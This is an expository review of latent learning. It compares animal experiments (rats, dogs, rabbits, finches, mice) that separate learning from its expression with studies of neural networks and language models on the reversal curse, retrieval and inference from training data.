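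Tolman and Gleitman went further in 1949 by rewarding both choices equally. Over nine days, each rat visited two distinctive boxes, one on each side of a T-shaped maze, and found food in both. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, where they fed the rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and let the rat choose. Of the 25 rats, 22 avoided the side with the shock box. If each rat had chosen at random, the probability of 22 or more avoiding that side would have been less than one in 12,000.

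Different habit strengths can't easily explain this choice, because both turns had led to food equally often and neither had ever led to a shock. The rats must have combined what they learned in the maze with what they learned in the other room. One possible flaw is that the shock box itself went back into the maze and might have carried a frightened rat's scent. A stimulus-response theorist could also suggest that sights near the shock box aroused slight fear, which turned the rat away. That account replaces the map with a chain of associations, but it still allows the rat to learn which sights go with which box before the information is useful.

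Brogden removed the reward from the first stage of learning in *Sensory Pre-Conditioning* (1939). He presented a bell and a light together to dogs 200 times, with no food or shock. He then followed one of the two, for example the bell, with a shock to the leg until the dog lifted its leg whenever the bell rang. Finally, he presented the light alone. The dogs often lifted the leg to the light, although no shock had ever followed it. Control dogs that had received the same shock training, but not the earlier pairings, almost never did.

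The control group rules out the possibility that dogs trained to fear one signal will react to any signal. So the dogs had learned during the first stage that the bell and the light went together, although their leg movements had not shown it. The shock training could not have taught them this, since the light was absent, but it gave them a way to show it, much as the food did in the maze. A strict behaviourist might still say that the dogs responded during the first stage by turning towards the bell and the light, and that these small movements formed the link.

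### Dogs under curare

To test whether learning requires the animal to make the response, experimenters have to prevent the response during training and then allow it. Solomon and Turner (1962) did this by giving dogs curare, a drug that paralyses the skeletal muscles by blocking signals from nerve to muscle. A respirator kept the dogs breathing, and their brains could still process sounds and shocks.

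Before the paralysis, the dogs learned that when a visual signal appeared, they could avoid a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Then, while they were paralysed, Solomon and Turner played them two tones. A shock followed one tone but never the other. After the dogs had recovered, the researchers played both tones without any shocks. The dogs tended to press the panel when they heard the tone that had come before shocks, and did so much less when they heard the other.

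The tone without shocks served as the control. Each dog had heard both tones under the same drug, so general nervousness after the procedure would have affected its responses to both. The test included no shocks, so the dogs must have learned which tone was dangerous earlier, while they were unable to move.

The dogs already knew how to press the panel, so while paralysed they learned only what a tone meant. Curare does not stop the heart and glands from responding, so a dog's heart could still have raced when it heard the tones. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that an animal must practise the muscular response to learn, but it does not rule out every theory in which learning depends on some bodily reaction.

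### Blocked expression and blocked learning in rabbits

Curare acts at the last step, between nerve and muscle. When experimenters instead block a site inside the brain, the animal may fail to respond either because learning takes place at that site or because the site only carries the result of learning to the muscles. Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993) distinguished between these possibilities in *Localization of a Memory Trace in the Mammalian Brain*.

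They used eyeblink conditioning in rabbits. A tone sounds shortly before a puff of air reaches the eye, and after many repetitions the rabbit blinks at the tone, before the puff arrives. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is essential for this learned blink. Its signal passes through the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of cells deep within the cerebellum, to the red nucleus in the midbrain, and from there to the cells that control the eyelid:

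tone and air puff → cerebellum → red nucleus → eyelid

The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, into either the red nucleus or the region of the cerebellum that includes the interpositus nucleus. They trained the rabbits while that site was inactive and later continued the training without the drug.

| Site silenced during training | Learned blinks during training | Learned blinks once the drug was gone |
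|---|---|---|
| Red nucleus | None | Present at once, at a trained level |
| Cerebellar region | None | None at first, then gradual learning as in untrained rabbits |

During training, neither group blinked at the tone, so the two looked the same. Only after the block was removed was it clear that the rabbits with a silenced red nucleus had learned and those with a silenced cerebellum had not, though both had received just as many tones and puffs. The first group must have formed the memory outside the red nucleus, so that nucleus was part of the pathway that produces the blink but was not needed to store the memory.

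The cerebellar group is also evidence that the other rabbits did not learn the blink during the test. Both groups received further tones and puffs after the drug had worn off, so if a few of these had been enough to teach the blink, the cerebellar group would have started blinking immediately too. This group serves the same purpose as the never-taught model in a test of unlearning.

However, silencing the cerebellum also cuts off its signals to other areas, so a memory stored in one of those areas might have failed to form. The red nucleus result excludes one such site. Krupa and Thompson excluded more in 1995 by blocking the superior cerebellar peduncle, the bundle of fibres that carries the interpositus nucleus's output to the rest of the brain. Those rabbits did not blink at the tone during training, but they did once the block was gone. The memory must therefore have formed without that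 output reaching its targets, which makes the cerebellum by far the most likely site. The experiments do not show how much of the memory is in the interpositus nucleus and how much is in the cerebellar cortex above it.

### A change of pitch that the bird had not sung

The same comparison works for a skill that an animal normally improves by practice. In *Covert Skill Learning in a Cortical-Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2012), Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard trained Bengalese finches to change the pitch of one syllable in their song. The pitch varies slightly each time a finch sings the syllable. The researchers played a burst of noise whenever the pitch fell on the wrong side of a threshold, and a normal bird gradually shifts its pitch to avoid the noise.

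A circuit called the anterior forebrain pathway, which includes part of the basal ganglia, contributes to this learning. It influences song by sending signals to a separate motor region that controls singing. During training, the researchers used a drug to block those signals at the motor region. The birds kept singing and hearing the noise, but their pitch did not shift as it normally would. When the researchers removed the block after training, the pitch immediately moved to the better range.

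The birds had no chance to improve gradually after the block ended, so they must have learned during it. As a control, the researchers silenced the pathway's output nucleus during training instead of blocking its signals further downstream, and those birds did not learn. Learning therefore required activity within the pathway but not the pathway's influence on the song.

Unlike the paralysed dogs, these finches were singing throughout the training. Other brain regions produced the small variations in pitch, and the pathway could apparently register which variations avoided the noise. Charlesworth and colleagues infer that the pathway must receive a detailed copy of the commands that those regions send to the muscles. So although the finches had never practised the new average pitch, they did have relevant experience, because they had often sung individual notes in the right range.

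### Learning a place without swimming to it

Preventing movement can also prevent learning, but experiments in the water maze show how hard this is to interpret. The maze is a pool with a platform hidden just below the surface, and a rat has to find the platform using landmarks around the room. In tests of latent learning, the experimenter places the rat directly on the platform, so that it sees the landmarks without swimming there. *Hippocampal development and the dissociation of cognitive-spatial mapping from motor performance* (Devan, Magalis and colleagues, 2015) describes the results as mixed. One group reported in 1989 that such rats learned the platform's location but soon forgot it, then retracted the finding the same year because they could not find the effect.

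One interpretation is that a rat has to move through a place to map it. A study of people in a virtual version of the maze suggested the same. If so, passive placement fails because it removes the movement that learning requires, and a rat's poor performance afterwards is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

Brain damage can also separate knowledge of a place from the ability to get there. In an earlier experiment that Devan and colleagues review, some rats had damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other regions, and others had damage to the caudate-putamen, part of the basal ganglia. The rats with fornix damage circled the pool at a roughly constant distance from the wall and bumped into the platform fairly quickly. The rats with caudate damage were much slower because they kept swimming along the wall.

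The researchers then removed the platform and recorded where the rats searched, an unrewarded test like the one Moore and Kuchibhotla describe in trained mice. The slow rats concentrated their search near the platform's former position almost as much as normal rats did, but the faster rats did not. Measuring only escape time would have led to the wrong conclusion about which rats knew where the platform was.

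### Unlearning without making the response

A rat that has learned to run for food will usually stop if the food no longer appears, which psychologists call extinction. On Hull's account, extinction requires the rat to run and go unrewarded. In latent extinction, the experimenter confines the rat with an empty dish in the place where the food used to be. If the rat later runs less, it has learned that the food is gone without making an unrewarded run.

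Goodman and Packard (2015), in *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction Protocols*, tested whether this depends on what the rat had learned. They started each rat from the north or south arm of a plus-shaped maze. In one experiment, food was always in the east arm, so the 21 rats had to learn a place. In another, 25 rats learned always to turn left, which led east from one start and west from the other.

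After eight days of training, the researchers divided the rats in the place experiment into three groups of seven. Over three days, one group made ten runs a day to the empty dish, a second spent ten one-minute periods a day behind a transparent barrier at the end of the east arm, and a third stayed out of the maze. The next day, every rat made four test runs without food, and the person scoring them did not know which group each rat was in. The main measure was how often a rat still went straight to the old food dish.

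Both forms of extinction worked. The confined rats headed for the old food dish about as rarely as the rats that had made the unrewarded runs, and took even longer to reach it. Rats are often slower and less accurate at the start of a day, which could have looked like extinction, so Goodman and Packard compared the test with the first four runs of the last training day rather than the last four. The rats that had stayed out of the maze showed no significant decline by this measure, so three days without practice can't explain the change.

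In the rats that had learned to turn left, by contrast, unrewarded runs extinguished the habit but confinement did not. These rats had found food in two arms, so the researchers divided the confinement periods between the two arms. They gave an additional group twice as many periods, so that each arm had the full ten a day, and latent extinction was still ineffective.

Goodman and Packard suggest that confinement teaches the rat something about a place. A rat that runs east because it expects food there can use this information, but a rat that turns left out of habit cannot, because its habit isn't tied to any place. Earlier experiments from their laboratory in a straight runway support the idea that two kinds of learning are involved. Inactivating the hippocampus impaired latent extinction but not ordinary extinction, while inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits,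 impaired ordinary extinction but not latent extinction.

Each group in the plus maze had only six or seven rats. The place experiment also had no control group confined somewhere that had never held food, so time in the maze might alone have reduced running, for example by frustrating the rats. This explanation is less likely because the left-turning rats spent at least as long behind the barrier and kept turning left.

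## Unrewarded test trials and brain recordings in mice

Tolman's rats showed what they had learned once food appeared. Taking the reward away can have a similar effect in mice already working for water. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, trained thirsty mice to lick a spout for water when they heard a target tone and not to lick when they heard a foil tone. Mice that licked at the foil got no water and waited 7–9 seconds for the next trial, instead of the 2–3 seconds they waited after correctly holding back.

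Each mouse had about 400 rewarded trials a day. At some point in the session, a motor moved the spout out of sight and out of reach of the whiskers, and the mouse heard the same two tones for another 20–40 trials. The researchers still recorded whether the mouse licked.

| Stage of training | Spout | Licked at target | Licked at foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials 0–500 (7 mice) | Present | 82% | 78% |
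| Trials 0–500 (7 mice) | Removed | 36% | 25% |
| Trials 1,500–2,000 (14 mice) | Present | 96% | 81% |
| Trials 1,500–2,000 (14 mice) | Removed | 93% | 19% |

In the first 500 trials, the mice did not reliably distinguish the tones with or without the spout, so removing it does not by itself make a mouse discriminate. By trials 1,500–2,000, they licked in response to nearly every tone when the spout was present but mostly ignored the foil when the spout was absent. The test probably did not teach them the difference, because neither tone led to water during it. When the spout returned, they resumed licking in response to the foil, on 78% of trials compared with 82% just before the test.

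### The sensitivity index

A mouse that becomes keener to lick will score more hits (licks at the target) and also more false alarms (licks at the foil). To separate this keenness from the ability to tell the tones apart, Kuchibhotla and colleagues used the sensitivity index d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ assumes that each tone produces an internal signal that varies from trial to trial, and that the mouse licks whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. It is the distance between the average signals for the two tones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ the same.

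For trials 1,500–2,000, the group's rewarded rates give a d′ of z(0.96) − z(0.81) = 1.75 − 0.88 = 0.87. The unrewarded rates give z(0.93) − z(0.19) = 1.48 + 0.88, or about 2.4. The paper calculates d′ for each mouse and then averages the results, which gives 0.40 in the rewarded trials just before the test, 2.46 during the test and 0.53 afterwards.

The two methods give different results because z is not linear. Suppose one mouse licks at 99% of both tones and another licks at 93% of targets and 63% of foils. Their average rates, 96% and 81%, give a d′ of 0.87, but their individual d′ values are 0 and 1.14, which average 0.57. In the actual data, much of the difference comes from the choice of trials used to calculate the rates. The hit rate in the rewarded trials just before the test was 91%, and using the hit and false-alarm rates from those trials lowers the group's d′ to about 0.45.

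Kuchibhotla and colleagues counted a mouse as expert once its d′ exceeded 2 and its false-alarm rate fell below 50%. The seven mice they followed throughout training reached this level after an average of 1,765 trials when tested without reward and 4,728 when tested with it. The number of trials also varied much less between mice when they were tested without reward, ranging from 1,348 to 2,332, compared with 2,187 to 8,838 with reward.

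After 60–150 unrewarded trials in total, spread over several days, the mice began to stop responding, apparently because they had learned that no spout meant no water. The researchers therefore used each mouse's unrewarded results only until its hit rate peaked, because a later fall in licking would look like forgetting.

### Levers, food cups and shocks

The mice licked the same spout that delivered the water, so seeing it might have tempted them to lick. In another version of the task, mice pressed a lever, and the spout appeared only briefly to deliver water after a correct press. In trials 1,500–2,000, they pressed for 95% of targets and 80% of foils when water was available, and for 87% of targets and 38% of foils when it was not. The mice still discriminated better without water, but their 38% false-alarm rate was twice that in the licking version, so the spout may have contributed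 to the original result.

Six rats could move freely during a task in which the food cup was always present. A tone alone signaled food, while a light followed by the same tone signaled no food. Early in training, the rats spent 61% of the scoring period at the cup after the food signal and 50% after the no-food signal. In unrewarded tests, the figures were 70% and 31%.

In all these tasks, better discrimination meant doing less in response to the wrong signal, and an animal might do less simply because it has stopped expecting a reward. A 1984 experiment by Holland and Lamarre helps here because the reinforcer was a shock. Eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water. A tone alone warned of a shock, while a light followed by the tone was safe, and frightened rats pressed less. In tests without shocks, the rats pressed more than before after the safe signal, while their response to the dangerous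 signal stayed about as low as it had been. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement can mask discrimination. It does not support the claim that animals learn long before they show it, because the researchers tested these rats only at the end of training. The same limit applies to another lever task with seven rats.

Two ferrets also discriminated between trains of clicks better in unrewarded trials. The researchers followed only one of them throughout its training.

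### Same associations, different read-out

Kuchibhotla and colleagues explain the gap with a small network model. Each tone excites a unit that triggers licking, with total strength E, and also inhibits it through a second unit, with total strength I. The probability of a lick is

P(lick) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E − cI)/σ))

Here σ is the amount of noise in the decision, and c depends on the context. It is 1 in unrewarded trials and smaller when a reward is available, which weakens the inhibition. In fits to individual mice, c in rewarded trials ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. When the model licks in a rewarded block, it adjusts the connections behind E and I according to the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. These connections don't change in unrewarded blocks.

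With made-up strengths, σ = 1 and a rewarded c of 0.35, the model behaves much like the mice.

| Tone | E | I | P(lick), unrewarded | P(lick), rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 1 | 95% | 97% |
| Foil | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 81% |

Two simpler explanations fit worse. If reward only made choices more or less random, it would multiply E − I by some positive number. That can't change its sign, so removing the reward could not move the false-alarm rate from above 50% to below it. If reward added a constant urge to lick, removing enough of it to bring false alarms from 81% to 19% would also cut hits from 96% to about 57%, but the mice still licked at 93% of targets.

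Because c stays fixed during training, the model's performance in rewarded trials improves only as the associations get stronger. In the example, the model licks at the foil less than half the time in unrewarded trials once I exceeds 3. In rewarded trials, I has to exceed 3 ÷ 0.35, or about 8.6. On this account, a mouse that looks expert without the spout has learned which tone is the foil, but it has not finished learning.

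The fit also depends on some generous assumptions. One, based on data from three animals, is that discrimination became perfect after each animal's unrewarded hit rate peaked. The researchers attribute individual differences to context instead of "smartness" because changes in the context parameter c could account for 99.7% of the variation among the mice, compared with 75% for learning rates. Each percentage compares how far one parameter could move the learning curve across its fitted range with how far real curves strayed from the average. The percentages are not shares of a total, so differences in learning speed may still matter a good deal.

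Improvement across unrewarded tests with no rewarded training in between would count against the model. Evidence that the slow improvement in rewarded trials requires a separate kind of learning, such as learning to hold back when water is available, would also count against it.

### Why a mouse might lick at the wrong tone

The model does not explain why reward would weaken inhibition. Kuchibhotla and colleagues suggest that reward makes mice impulsive, and the mice did respond faster when water was available. The researchers also suggest that licking at both tones may be a sensible way to explore early in training, because it brings in the most water at that stage.

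The timing of the trials allows a rough check of when that would be true. Suppose each trial lasts the full 3.15 seconds, the two tones are equally common, and every wait is at the middle of its range. In the first 500 trials, a mouse that licked as the mice did without the spout would earn about 1.6 drops of water a minute, while one that licked at every tone would earn 3.2. By trials 1,500–2,000, licking as they did without the spout would earn 3.9 drops a minute, and licking as they did with it only 3.3. Licking at the foil was by then slowing the mice down. But they lost time more than water, because each session had a roughly fixed number of trials, and a very thirsty mouse may care most about not missing a target.

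Both explanations concern why the mice failed to use what they had learned. Under either one, the mice must have had some information about which tone went with water, because the same mice licked five times as often at one tone as at the other in the unrewarded trials. The explanations leave more doubt about how complete that knowledge was.

Rewarded trials can provide some of the same evidence if researchers measure more than whether a mouse licks. Moore and Kuchibhotla report that mice began to hesitate before licking at the foil much earlier than they stopped licking at it. They also point out that the unrewarded test is not a direct measure of knowledge either, because it still depends on a response the animal learned through reward.

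Moore and Kuchibhotla add that averaging can make sudden learning look gradual. If seven mice each improve abruptly, but at different points between 2,000 and 9,000 trials, their average curve will rise slowly over that range. They recommend aligning each animal's data to the point when it reaches a set level of performance before comparing brain activity across animals.

### Silencing the auditory cortex

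Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, used the same kind of task to study what the auditory cortex contributes. According to their June 2024 preprint, mice again discriminated in unrewarded trials well before they did in rewarded ones. This repetition is useful but not independent, since Kuchibhotla was also the senior researcher on the new study.

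The researchers used eight mice with a light-sensitive protein that let blue light activate inhibitory cells, which then silenced the surrounding excitatory cells. They shone the light onto the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain in a random 90% of rewarded trials. The cortex worked normally in the other 10% and in all the unrewarded trials. Eight control mice received the same light but lacked the protein.

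A mouse that does badly while its auditory cortex is silenced may just be hearing the tones poorly. If it also does badly in trials without silencing, earlier silencing has probably interfered with its learning. Mice with the protein did worse than controls in both kinds of trial. In unrewarded trials without silencing, they were slower to learn the difference between the tones. They also lagged in rewarded trials without silencing, even when the researchers compared mice starting from the day each reached 65% accuracy in the unrewarded test. That could mean learning to perform with water available is a separate process, but it doesn't refute the 2019 model, because silencing could also have slowed the later growth of the same associations.

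During training, these mice did better in intact trials than in silenced ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned the task with a silenced cortex and could not apply that learning when the cortex was working. Silencing the visual cortex in another eight mice did not impair performance, so the light itself was not the problem.

The effect of silencing on performance faded as the mice became expert. To rule out that repeated silencing had changed the cortex, the researchers trained four more mice for 18 days without light and then silenced the auditory cortex. Accuracy did not change significantly. Four mice is a small sample for showing no effect, but the result agrees with the gradual fading in the others. Drieu and colleagues suggest that the cortex may train deeper brain structures that later take over, though they did not test this.

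### What a decoder could read on the first day

The researchers also recorded thousands of excitatory cells in the auditory cortex, tracking many of them for weeks. Five mice learned the task while three others only heard the tones. **A decoder could accurately identify the tone from this activity on the first day of training, before the mice could have known which tone led to water, and it did not improve as they learned.** Measuring decoding accuracy alone would therefore have missed the learning.

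The number of cells that responded to either training tone fell somewhat with learning. But silencing the cortex only while the tone played slowed learning, though less than silencing it for the whole trial, so the cortex's response to the tone still contributed to learning. Steady decoding accuracy could not have shown this contribution, just as a probe can't test everything that removing a direction from a network's activations can.

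This pattern may not hold for harder tasks. Drieu and colleagues deliberately chose pure tones that are easy to distinguish, three-quarters of an octave apart, and they expect difficult perceptual tasks to sharpen the representation of the stimulus. In a task where mice had to locate an object by touch, *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* found that sensory information in the touch cortex increased from the start of training, and that the animals came to use it more efficiently.

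### Cells that predicted a reward

Activity in the auditory cortex after the tone did change. In a group of 155 cells, Drieu and colleagues found a signal that appeared late in the trial when a mouse licked in response to the target tone. After checking several other possibilities, they interpret it as a prediction of reward.

| Possible source of the signal | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A delayed response to the tone | It was absent when the mouse heard the target but did not lick |
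| Drinking the water | It was just as strong in unrewarded trials |
| The amount of licking | It was unchanged in unrewarded trials, where mice licked much less |
| Starting to lick | It was absent when mice licked spontaneously between training blocks |

The signal emerged within the first 40 correct licks at the target, on the first day of training. It strengthened as the mice learned, then weakened once they were expert. Drieu and colleagues describe this as latent knowledge, present in the cortex long before it showed in behaviour. Early in training, however, the same signal often appeared when mice licked at the foil, so predicting water after the target does not mean that a mouse already knew the foil was different. The first 40 trials may have taught the mice only that tones lead to water. That would fit the 2019 mice, whose licking at both tones rose before they began to discriminate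 in unrewarded trials.

The signal may also help explain the false alarms. In one mouse, the researchers examined 423 rewarded trials in which it licked at the foil, and detected the signal in 101 of them. They interpret those 101 as errors of knowledge, in which the mouse wrongly expected water. In the other 322 trials, it apparently licked without expecting any. Across the mice, errors with the signal were most common while the mice were learning to tell the tones apart, and became rare later.

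The recordings are evidence that many of the later false alarms did not come from confusing the tones. They don't establish that the animals were "testing the boundaries of their knowledge", which is how Johns Hopkins University's (2025) announcement of the study described some apparent mistakes. A missing prediction is equally compatible with an impulsive lick, and a prediction would also count as missing if its signal was too weak for the classification to detect.

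To find out whether activity just after a lick contributes to learning, the researchers used light to silence the auditory cortex at that point. The light came on too late to affect the lick that triggered it, so any effect had to appear in later trials. When they silenced the cortex after correct licks, mice were slower to discriminate, but their accuracy in unrewarded tests over the first six days did not fall. When they silenced it after false alarms, mice were slower to discriminate and their accuracy in those tests also fell. Auditory cortex activity after a mistake therefore seems to help mice learn to avoid it. However, the light silenced the whole area, so the experiment doesn't show that the 155 cells in particular cause this effect.

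### Cells active when mice held back

Another 704 cells, almost a third of those followed in the learning mice, were active late in the trial when a mouse correctly held back from licking at the foil. If the mouse licked, their activity dropped abruptly at the first lick. The late activity was absent when a mouse failed to lick at the target, and it weakened when the mouse briefly lost interest in the task. It therefore seems to accompany active restraint rather than just the absence of licking.

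When mice held back early in training, this activity was about as strong as it was in experts, although they held back much less often. If the activity does restrain licking, mice could already restrain themselves early in training, and they slowly came to do so more often when water was available. Silencing the auditory cortex throughout the trial made mice lick in response to the foil on more trials (false alarms) and lick more on those trials. Silencing it only during the tone also increased the number of false alarms, but not the amount of licking in each. This difference is the best evidence that the late activity itself helps mice hold back, though here too the light also silenced many other cells.

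## Tests of latent learning in networks, and the comparison with animals

Ignoring the foil saved the mice several seconds a trial, so they had a reason to learn the difference between the tones. Tolman's rats had no comparable reason to learn the way to an empty box. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) ask whether neural networks learn as those rats did, picking up information that their current task does not need but a later one might. They conclude that networks mostly don't. Nobody trained or instructed these networks to hold anything back, so their missing answers have a different cause from refusals or denials.

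Their example is a network trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". They describe four ways to test it and predict that it will fail only one.

| Text in the prompt | Question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | Right |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Wrong |

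If a network can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" without help from the prompt, it has stored the fact that Plato taught Aristotle. If it can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the prompt includes the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", it can reverse the relation. If it still can't answer the second question without that sentence, neither a missing fact nor an inability to reverse relations explains the failure.

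### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had already found this failure in large language models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 facts the name always came first, and in another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. They then asked the model about the facts in new wordings.

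| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question gave the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than the name of some other invented celebrity. Adding other facts in both orders, enlarging the dataset and changing the model's size or family did not help. Yet the same kind of model easily reverses a fact in its prompt.

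The training objective suggests why. A language model learns to predict the next token, so training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. Nothing in that step depends on having to predict A from B later. A system with consistent probabilities would get the reverse direction for free, through Bayes' rule:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) ÷ P(description)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, and the model gives a description a probability of 0.5 after "Daphne Barrington" and 0.0001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "Daphne Barrington" when the description comes first should be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 999 × 0.0001), or 83%. But a network predicts the description from the name and the name from the description separately, and the two predictions need not satisfy the rule.

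Tests on real facts provide weaker evidence. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. Berglund and colleagues didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private people. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry, so that training is less likely to be the explanation.

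Other training objectives reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different objective, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversals.

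These remedies probably do not produce latent learning. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training that hides words anywhere in a sentence and makes the model restore them. On facts about invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for a version of Gemma 3 that combined hidden words with next-token prediction. But the models learned the reverse direction only when training required it. When the researchers stopped hiding the first name in each fact, so that the model never had to produce A from B, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check.

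Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a shared internal record of each fact. The activations for "A > B" remained far from those for "B < A". A linear classifier often could not tell from the change in activations between two statements whether one was the reverse of the other. This suggests the models store the two directions as separate entries, although the test could not detect a nonlinear connection between them.

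### Codebooks, reversals and mazes

Lampinen and colleagues built tests in which they controlled all of the network's training data. One used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into symbols from a larger set. The training text included the definition of every codebook and messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of all the encoded messages, so those symbols' translations appeared only in the definition. At test time, the network had to encode messages made up entirely of those symbols, without the definition in the prompt.

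The network could recite the definition, including the translations it needed. It could also encode the symbols correctly when the definition was in the prompt, but without it there, it scored close to zero. The pattern was the same on 20,000 invented relations, such as "X contains Y". Training included the reverse of all but 200 of them, but the network still failed to reverse those 200.

The network learned to predict the definitions token by token, as its training objective required, but training never required it to use those particular translations to encode a message. It learned the facts but could use them only in the form it had been trained on, so "learning what the task does not need" is a slightly misleading description of what failed.

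The maze tests come closer to the animal experiments. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, the agent had to go to 15 of them, and it often passed the other five, which it never had to find. The researchers then told it to go to one of those five. They trained some agents by reinforcement learning on images of 3,072 mazes, and others to imitate the best routes through 100 smaller mazes drawn in text characters. Both kinds of agent did much worse on the untrained objects than on the trained ones. They still reached some of the untrained objects, but an agent can do that by wandering, so a score above zero isn't evidence that it remembered where the object was.

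### What retrieval adds

The researchers then gave the networks access to past episodes by placing at least one relevant episode in the prompt, usually among several irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The networks now did very well on the untrained codebook symbols and the missing reversals. The maze agents also improved, but still did far worse than on trained objects.

Retrieving only irrelevant episodes did not help, and neither did training on more text at once, so the gain came from the content of the retrieved episodes. The networks also had to be trained to use their prompts. When Lampinen and colleagues removed training documents that stated a relation in both directions, retrieval raised the score on the missing reversals to only about 12%. A similar change left the codebook score at about 6%.

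This makes a good case for giving networks a searchable memory, but it doesn't show that the weights held the reversals in some hidden form, because the network can read the answer from the prompt when it contains "Plato taught Aristotle". Whether the answer was latent knowledge depends on whether the system includes a record of the network's experiences, since the network could use the stored fact to answer only with that record. The researchers also chose which episodes to retrieve, whereas a practical system would have to find the right one among everything it had seen.

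Lampinen and colleagues compare this store of episodes to the hippocampus, which is important for memories of particular events. They cite a 1968 study that found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, and a 1982 study that did find it. They therefore claim only that memory for episodes contributes to some forms of latent learning.

### How associations can supply the answer

A network may answer a latent question without using the fact being tested. Suppose the training text never states that eagles have wings, but says that eagles are birds and that many other birds have wings. The network may pick "wings" because the word often appears in text about birds, whether or not it has inferred that eagles have wings.

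Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a hierarchy of 1,100 invented entities and questions with 64 possible answers. When associations pointed to the right answer, even the network without retrieval did fairly well on reversals. When the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right answer, so that all the options had similar associations, scores fell with and without retrieval. Much of the network's earlier success came from knowing which kinds of thing go together, so the first result alone would have overstated its ability to reverse facts.

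### Inferring what training never stated

Other experiments seem to contradict this account. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". They gave no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather. To succeed, the models had to connect the two statements and reply in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

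The models failed when trained on one fixed wording of each description. With 300 paraphrases of each, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company. One comparison showed that the variety of the text mattered, not just the number of times the model had read a fact. The researchers kept the amount of training text the same and changed only how much of it was paraphrased. Accuracy was about zero when none of the text was paraphrased and clearly above the untrained model's 2% when a tenth of it was.

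Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, went further by training models on data that never stated the fact. They gave GPT-3.5 thousands of distances between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply match the hidden city to a nearby one. They used five hidden cities and trained ten models, each with different code numbers.

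When asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. As a baseline, the researchers asked the same questions about the wrong code numbers. The models did worse on these, whereas a model that merely tended to answer "Paris" would have done equally well.

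In another test, the models saw only the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the model gave each option. However, absolute accuracy was low, and in a further task the models learned some functions well and others hardly at all.

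Putting the training examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them. With up to 200 examples and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, since fine-tuning used far more examples and the researchers did not try to optimise the prompts. Even so, the failure makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models worked out the city during the test from recalled distances. They probably learned its identity during training. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks could use information in the prompt but not information in their weights.

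### Unstated and unneeded information

The results may differ because the unstated facts were useful for some training tasks but not others. A model that has to predict thousands of distances from City 50337 benefits from representing where the city is, and GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris. No document stated that the city was Paris, but inferring this helped the model predict the training data. The secret word that Cywiński and colleagues' models inferred from hints was also unstated but useful. Learning that Aristotle's teacher was Plato, however, does not help a model finish the sentence "Plato taught".

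This also explains why one kind of reversal succeeds. Models that had learned a function from examples of its inputs and outputs could often find the input from the output, although training always gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this worked because the functions were simple and the models could already invert them after pretraining. A model that has learned that a function adds 14 can subtract 14, but no comparable rule leads from a film to the invented name of its director.

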